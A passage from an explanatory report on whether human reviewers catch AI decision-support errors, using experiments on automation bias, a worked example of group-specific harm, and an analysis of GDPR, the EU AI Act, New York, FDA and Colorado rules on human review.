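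Group B may not gain from advice, although this evidence suggests it should because the reviewers are better than the model there. In those experiments the AI was weaker than the people across the whole task. The office's model is better than the reviewers in four cases out of five, so they have good reason to trust it and may trust it in group B too. The hospital clinicians described earlier, who saw a sound model and a biased one in the same session, lost far more from the biased one than they gained from the sound one.

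Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, applied the method to experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). People gained a lot from working with AI when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

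The comparison with the better of the human or the AI working alone rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the 2024 analysis even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

### Refusing a better model

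In 1,000 cases, dropping the model altogether to protect group B would prevent about 9 errors in that group and add about 87 in group A. The people in group A who would wrongly lose a benefit or miss a diagnosis are harder to identify than those the model harms in group B, because nobody can point to the advice that would have saved them.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want to remove the reviewers. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argued that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make care worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will eventually be able to diagnose patients from messy real cases, but objects that the essay neglects what doctors contribute beyond diagnosis and choosing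 a treatment. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has an interest in the question, insists in a new framework that doctors remain central to care, according to Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

The 2024 meta-analysis supports the essay's claim about averages. Much then hangs on the word "consistently", as the office's options show.

| Who decides | Group A | Group B | All cases |
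|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without advice | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewers with advice | 90.9% | 75.4% | 87.8% |
| Model alone | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Reviewers, with advice only in group A | 90.9% | 80% | 88.7% |
| Model alone in group A, reviewers alone in group B | 95% | 80% | 92% |

In group A, reviewers who see the model's advice are 90.9% accurate, compared with 95% for the model alone, as the essay predicts. In group B, they are 75.4% accurate, compared with 70% for the model alone. Removing the reviewers would improve the average but leave group B with the worst result in the table. An average can therefore mislead people who want to automate a decision as easily as people who want a model to assist reviewers.

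The approaches in the last two rows do well because they treat the groups differently. Doing so may be impossible if the office doesn't know who belongs to which group, and offensive or unlawful if the groups are defined by something like ethnicity. Different treatment is easier to defend when the model's weakness depends on a feature of the case, such as the type of scan or whether a document is handwritten.

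Berger and colleagues studied an arrangement that treats everyone alike. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. They simulated this with the decisions in their ten datasets. In every dataset, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and the overall gain was 4.45 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. If all mistakes in the worked example were independent, the arrangement would raise accuracy to 94.4% in group A and 86.4% in group B, and the second person would be needed in 26% of cases.

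Assuming independence is too optimistic here as well. In the datasets, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, presumably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. At those rates, group B's accuracy would be about 77%, below the 80% that reviewers achieve without the model. The arrangement looks like a better default than ordinary advice, but the office would have to test it separately for each group.

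### Conditions that make reliance unsafe

An office will rarely know all the quantities in the formula, but it can look for conditions where the answer is likely to be bad or where nobody would find out if it were.

| Condition | Basis | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the model on a group it will be used for | Shown by experiment | Withhold the advice for that group until silent deployment and a simulation suggest that it helps |
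| The model or the cases have changed since the test | Shown by experiment | Fix the version, repeat the group tests after every update, and keep the power to switch the model off |
| Reviewers never learn which decisions were wrong | Inferred | Have experts judge a random sample each month and show reviewers the results by group |
| A wrong decision does harm that nobody can undo | Inferred | Require an independent second opinion before the harmful step, or postpone it |
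| People cannot contest a decision | Inferred | Tell them what evidence counted against them, and let someone who has not seen the advice decide again |
| One model advises on a very large number of cases | Conjectured | Introduce it gradually, limit each reviewer's caseload, and set an error rate at which its use stops |

The experiments show that clinicians and recruiters follow biased models, but they can't show how many untested models are biased. An office that hasn't tested its model on a group doesn't know which side of the break-even point it is on for that group.

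The best evidence on changes in an AI's accuracy comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

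Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. From the second set onwards, they did worse than people without advice. Requiring half of them to give their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last set, this half was right 52% of the time and the other half 65%. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants mistakenly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

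The last ten cases also paired sounds with the wrong pictures, so it is unclear which problem caused the harm. A real fault would rarely be so sudden or complete, and a slower decline would presumably be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a change, since they can monitor many cases at once.

They would have to monitor each group separately. An earlier update to the office's model raised its accuracy to 97.5% in group A and lowered it to 60% in group B. With the original switching rates, the advice would now add 12.5 points in group A and subtract 10.8 in group B. The average gain would still be 7.8 points, so a manager watching only that figure would not notice the change.

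Some evidence suggests that people and AI may work better together when people get feedback, meaning they learn the right answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. Compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone, the combination scored g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

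None of these experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain their results. Feedback also has to reveal the AI's errors. The doctors who treated an invented disease saw every outcome immediately but still believed the AI's worthless labels, because single outcomes did not show the error. An office should therefore show reviewers error rates by group as well as the result of each case.

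An error is worse when its harm is irreversible or when it can't be appealed. For the careful reviewers in group B, advice did more harm than good if a wrongful refusal was more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval. Suppose a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad if it stands, but only equally bad if an appeal quickly overturns it. If appeals overturn 80% of wrongful refusals, a wrongful refusal is on average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful approval, and the advice is worth having. If they overturn only 60%, the average rises to 4.6 and the advice does more harm than good.

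The Dutch benefits scandal suggests that an appeal on paper may achieve little, because people who struggle to answer official letters will probably struggle with appeals too. Nobody has tested this in an experiment. An office should count how many wrongful refusals its appeals correct in each group.

High volume is the weakest entry in the table. An office with 100,000 cases a year would make 920 extra errors in group B but avoid 8,720 in group A, so volume by itself doesn't change whether reliance is worthwhile. However, it may change how people work. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a "calibration debt" that builds up when repeated good experiences make people rely on a system more than the evidence justifies, while serious failures are too rare to correct them, but they present no data for it. If they are right, a reviewer who sees hundreds of sound recommendations for group A each week will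 check the next one for group B less carefully, and w will gradually rise without anyone intending it.

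## Do legal requirements for human review solve the problem?

Whether the office's model helps or harms group B depends largely on how often reviewers follow its wrong advice. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States often expect a person to check a model's recommendations, but the main rules don't require organisations to measure how well that person checks them.

| Rule | What it requires of human review | Does it require evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
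|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A person must take a real part in serious decisions, with some exceptions | No |
| New York City's bias audit law | Nothing | No, but someone must audit the tool |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people with authority must oversee high-risk systems | No |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Doctors must be able to review the basis of the advice | No, but separate rules for some imaging software do |
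| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | A trained person must reconsider a bad outcome on request, where commercially reasonable | No |

### Laws that stop applying when a person decides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it is based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

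Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a reviewer really takes part in the decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token involvement is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines include no test of whether the reviewer uses that authority well.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

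The ruling matters because the court considered how people use a score, not only who signs the decision. But the court set no numerical threshold for when a decision "draws strongly" on a score, and a high rate of agreement between decisions and scores would not prove that they do. The test also applies equally to heavy reliance on accurate and biased scores.

In February 2025 the court ruled on a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the relevant authority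 or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Such an explanation can expose a wrong fact or a strange choice of what to predict. For example, a patient who learned that higher past medical costs would have raised their health risk score might ask why the score measured cost. But an explanation of one person's result can't show how often the model is wrong for a group.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, the law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters weigh the output against other factors. The participants in the résumé experiment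 could also consider other factors, but they still followed the AI's bias.

For tools that the law does cover, an independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not count wrong recommendations, examine recruiters' final choices or cover age and disability. Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17 potential ones.

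### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and medical devices. Adding a human reviewer does not remove these duties. Draft European Commission guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a reviewer can't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it.

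Article 14, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26, from the same source, requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

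An organisation could do all of this and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had training in evaluating AI output, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also question whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it.

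Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border control. The second check helps less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 36%. If the same resemblances mislead them both every time, both will confirm 60%, as many as one person would alone.

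Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. But an office that never compares error rates by group will rarely find such a reason. The logs alone aren't enough to find one, because they don't show what the correct answers were.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.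 A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged older model without ever being subject to these oversight duties.

The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, under tight safeguards. This removes one obstacle to testing for bias between groups, though the regulation states that deployers have no duty to run such tests.

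A technical standard could still fill part of the gap, since a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that such standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. The German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight in August 2026, which was open for public comment until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that supply AI systems. Suppliers can test a system with sample users, but they don't control the workload or habits of the deployer's staff.

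Article 86 also gives affected people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. This right can apply even if a person made the final decision. The postponement did not name Article 86, but it delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use this right before December 2027.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors, provided the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the recommendation itself. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how they validated it. The FDA also became more lenient toward software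 that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

Exempt software reaches hospitals without FDA review, so catching its errors depends on doctors using the information provided to check its recommendations. The exemption requires that doctors be able to do this, but developers don't have to show that doctors actually do. In the 13-state trial, a biased model's advice misled clinicians who could have checked it themselves.

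The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and some of the FDA's rules for this software are much closer to a test of reliance. Developers of medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas on mammograms and some other images, must show that the software improves the performance of the people reading the images. The test must also include enough cases from important subsets of patients to estimate the software's own performance in each. The regulation's examples are mostly clinical and technical, such as other diseases and the type of imaging, so a developer could meet this requirement without comparing racial groups. An average improvement could also hide how well people read the images when the software is wrong. Still, the rule shows that a regulator can require evidence of how people perform when using the software.

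Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its requirement that organisations assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

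The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after a model has materially influenced a decision against them on matters such as work, credit, housing or public benefits. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". This last condition governs behaviour, so it is more demanding than the EU's requirement of awareness. But the law doesn't specify how to prove that a reviewer has met this condition, and organisations must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's attorney general must issue rules on the subject by 1 January 2027 and could use them to define a test.

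The law has large gaps. It exempts devices that the FDA oversees and most decisions by hospitals and health insurers. It also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so it might not cover a model like the one that chose Dutch benefit applications for checks. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties, with $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time staff in the first budget year. The law is more useful for measuring reliance, because developers must tell organisations about important updates and both must keep records for at least three years.

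### Does a reviewer make a flawed model look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed models seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a model by pointing out that a person has the final say, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of its own decision to use the model.

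In Wisconsin, for example, Eric Loomis objected that a court had used a COMPAS score in sentencing him even though its secrecy prevented him from challenging its accuracy. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, partly because they could disagree with the score. The court required written warnings about the score's limits, including its secrecy and concerns about racial bias. But a judge who reads these warnings still has no way to tell whether the score is wrong about the person in court.

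The Dutch benefits model would also have met a simple requirement for human review, because an official decided every application it selected. However, the official did not see the reasons for the score.

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), such as giving someone responsibility for the decision and treating the affected person with dignity. A claimant can tell an official about an illness or a lost letter that the file doesn't mention, and might have nobody to tell if no person had to decide or reconsider. A court can question the official about the reasons for a decision, and a superior can discipline the official.

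The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge wrong or discriminatory decisions if they don't know the reasons for them. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), Ji argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional who uses the system. A reviewer may remain formally responsible while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they are. For Ji, the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

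These arguments are compatible, because a person who is good at hearing appeals can still fail to notice that a model underrates group B. The experiments strongly support Green's claim that reviewers miss errors, at least when the errors are hard to check. His claim that review requirements encourage the use of flawed models is plausible but rests on legal and political examples, and it would be hard to measure how many models agencies would otherwise have rejected. The defence based on appeals is also weak in one respect, because appeals help only the people who make them. Human review is therefore worth keeping as a way to hear objections, but having it in place is not evidence that a model is safe.

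Green wants agencies to justify using a model at all, provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and submit both to public review and approval before adopting the model. He does not propose full automation.

### What a rule based on measured reliance would require

No law covered here sets out such a test for sensitive decisions in general. Based on the experiments described earlier, a rule would have to require at least the following:

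1. The organisation compares reviewers' decisions with and without the model's advice, using cases with known answers, and reports wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately for each group.
2. The reviewers are ordinary staff with their usual workload, and some of the advice contains realistic errors.
3. The organisation repeats the test after important updates and at fixed intervals, since habits can change even if the model does not.
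4. It records how often appeals succeed in each group, and gives appeals to someone who has not seen the advice.
5. An independent body checks the results, and the organisation withholds the advice from any group of cases that fails.

It would be simpler to set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but that would be a poor standard. Suppose the law required reviewers to reject at least half of the model's wrong advice when they would have been right without it. In the worked example, reviewers who reject 40% of it and accept 70% of right advice would fail, although the advice raises group A's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. Reviewers who reject exactly half would pass, although group B would lose 2.2 points:

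0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 9.8% − 12% = −2.2 points

They would have to reject about 59% of the wrong advice to break even in group B. The limit should therefore apply to errors in the final decisions about each group.

The rule would also have to require evidence that the advice does little or no harm, because a small test can easily miss real harm. Suppose the advice raises the error rate for group B from 20% to 26%. If the office tests 100 cases with advice and 100 without, it will find no statistically significant difference about 83% of the time. If the rule counted that result as a pass, offices would have an incentive to run small tests.

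A stricter rule could require the office to rule out a rise of 5 points or more with 95% confidence. If the advice made no difference, the office would need about 1,000 group B cases with advice and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of passing. It would need more if each reviewer judged many cases. Few offices could do this alone, so the developer could run the main study with reviewers from several customers. Each office could then check that its own staff behave similarly. If an office's reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

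An organisation could still cheat by choosing its best reviewers or warning them about the test, so the independent body should pick the reviewers and the dates. No test can prove that a model causes no extra errors, so lawmakers would have to set in the law how many extra errors it allows for a group before the model must be withdrawn.
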